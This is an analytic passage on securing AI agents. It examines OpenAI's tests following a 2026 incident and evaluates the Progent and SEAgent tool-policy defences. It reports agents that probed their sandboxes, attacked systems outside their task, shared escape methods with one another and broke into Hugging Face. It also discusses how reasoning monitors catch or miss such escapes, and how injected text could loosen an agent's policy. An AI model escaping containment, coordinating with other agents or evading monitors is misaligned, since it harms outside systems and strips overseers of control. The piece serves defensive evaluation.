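In these benchmarks, the danger comes from an attacker who plants text. In OpenAI's 2026 incident, the agents themselves looked for ways out of their sandboxes. OpenAI later tested whether the safeguards it lacked at the time would have made a difference.

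OpenAI built a new test of how often a model working on ExploitGym, the hacking test from the incident, tries to compromise systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt of a commercial product instead of the simpler set-up OpenAI uses for research models. The system prompt for Codex, a set of standing instructions from the developer, tells the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

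The result is impressive for such an easy change, but OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, so the figure doesn't show which of them helped. It also doesn't show how common the behaviour was to begin with. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and names the Codex harness, but in its public summary it names the ChatGPT harness.

A 100-fold drop also doesn't make an incident 100 times less likely. If 1,000 agents took the test and 10% would normally attack other systems, the change would reduce the number of attackers from 100 to one. But the agents in the incident shared their discoveries on a message board, so one that found a way out could have shown it to the others. Better instructions make an attempt less likely, but a sandbox is still needed to contain an agent that makes one.

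OpenAI also tried Codex's reviewing model on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company examined. The commercial filters for hacking would have flagged the agents' high-risk work on ExploitGym too, but this result is less informative because the model's task in that test is to attack software.

According to OpenAI, the current version of the monitor that reads the models' reasoning would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This would have left time to stop the runs.

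However, after investigating the incident, OpenAI made the monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour involved. A high score therefore shows that the monitor can recognise this behaviour, but not that the early July version would have done so, or that the current one would catch a different kind of escape. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's developers had never seen. Since a monitor that alerted staff every hour would also have caught this incident, the test would also count false alarms.

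OpenAI tested its own system and had an interest in showing that the problem was solvable. Outside reviews haven't settled whether it is. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrated on what the agents did and why. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) examined the monitoring, but only as it stood up to 21 July, before the later changes.

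An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they had let a run continue despite the warning of 27 June. OpenAI's new rule on pausing activity after a severe alert may therefore matter as much as the monitor's accuracy.

### Expert policies, short tasks and set-up time

Progent and SEAgent both did well partly because people who understood security had prepared them. Ji and colleagues wrote SEAgent's four basic rules themselves. A language model suggested labels for the tools, and people then checked and corrected them. For the AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues set Progent in advance to always allow harmless read-only tools. They also found that handwritten rules could reduce attack success on ASB to zero, but they knew which tools the benchmark's attacks used, which a developer releasing an agent for general use would not know.

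Ordinary developers may also make mistakes when they write rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises an earlier version of Progent on these grounds, and warns that hostile text could lead the policy model to loosen the rules. Progent's comparison of old and new policies now catches such loosening if whoever approves the wider policy is paying attention, but it doesn't correct a policy that was too permissive from the start.

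The tasks in the timed experiments were short. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the unprotected agents needed less than a minute on average, while a coding agent may work for hours. Small error rates add up over that time. If a control wrongly refuses 1% of harmless actions, and each refusal is independent of the others, the chance of at least one wrong refusal in 200 steps is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The 1% figure is an assumption. An agent can often find another way to continue, so one refusal doesn't always ruin the task. But a benchmark with only three tool calls would rarely reveal the problem. Long tasks also give an agent more time to look for gaps in its sandbox. The main Progent and AgentSandbox tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is much less capable than the models that broke into Hugging Face.

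The main results for Progent, AgentSandbox and SEAgent do not include set-up time, although it was probably the most believable of the early developers' reasons for neglecting such controls. Shi and colleagues do show that a developer can add Progent to a LangChain agent in a few lines of code. Users can also route an existing agent through Progent without changing the agent's code, but this doesn't cover its built-in tools. Neither example shows how long a developer would take to get the rules right and fix whatever stopped working.

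The effort could still be worthwhile. SEAgent needed labels for 74 tools on AgentDojo. Assuming two minutes per tool, labelling them all would take about two and a half hours. If the rules then saved nearly seven minutes of prompts per task, as in the example above, they would save more time than the labelling took after 23 tasks. A company with thousands of users would recover the time within a day. But a volunteer who wanted to release a demonstration that weekend would do all the labelling, and other people would get most of the savings.

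Adding controls late can take far more time and work. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused two weeks of training on models meant for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A significant number of other research jobs had to wait until they met a tougher security standard. OpenAI was also responding to the growing abilities of its next model, so the incident doesn't account for the whole delay. The company said the work required substantial engineering effort but did not say how many people or hours it took.
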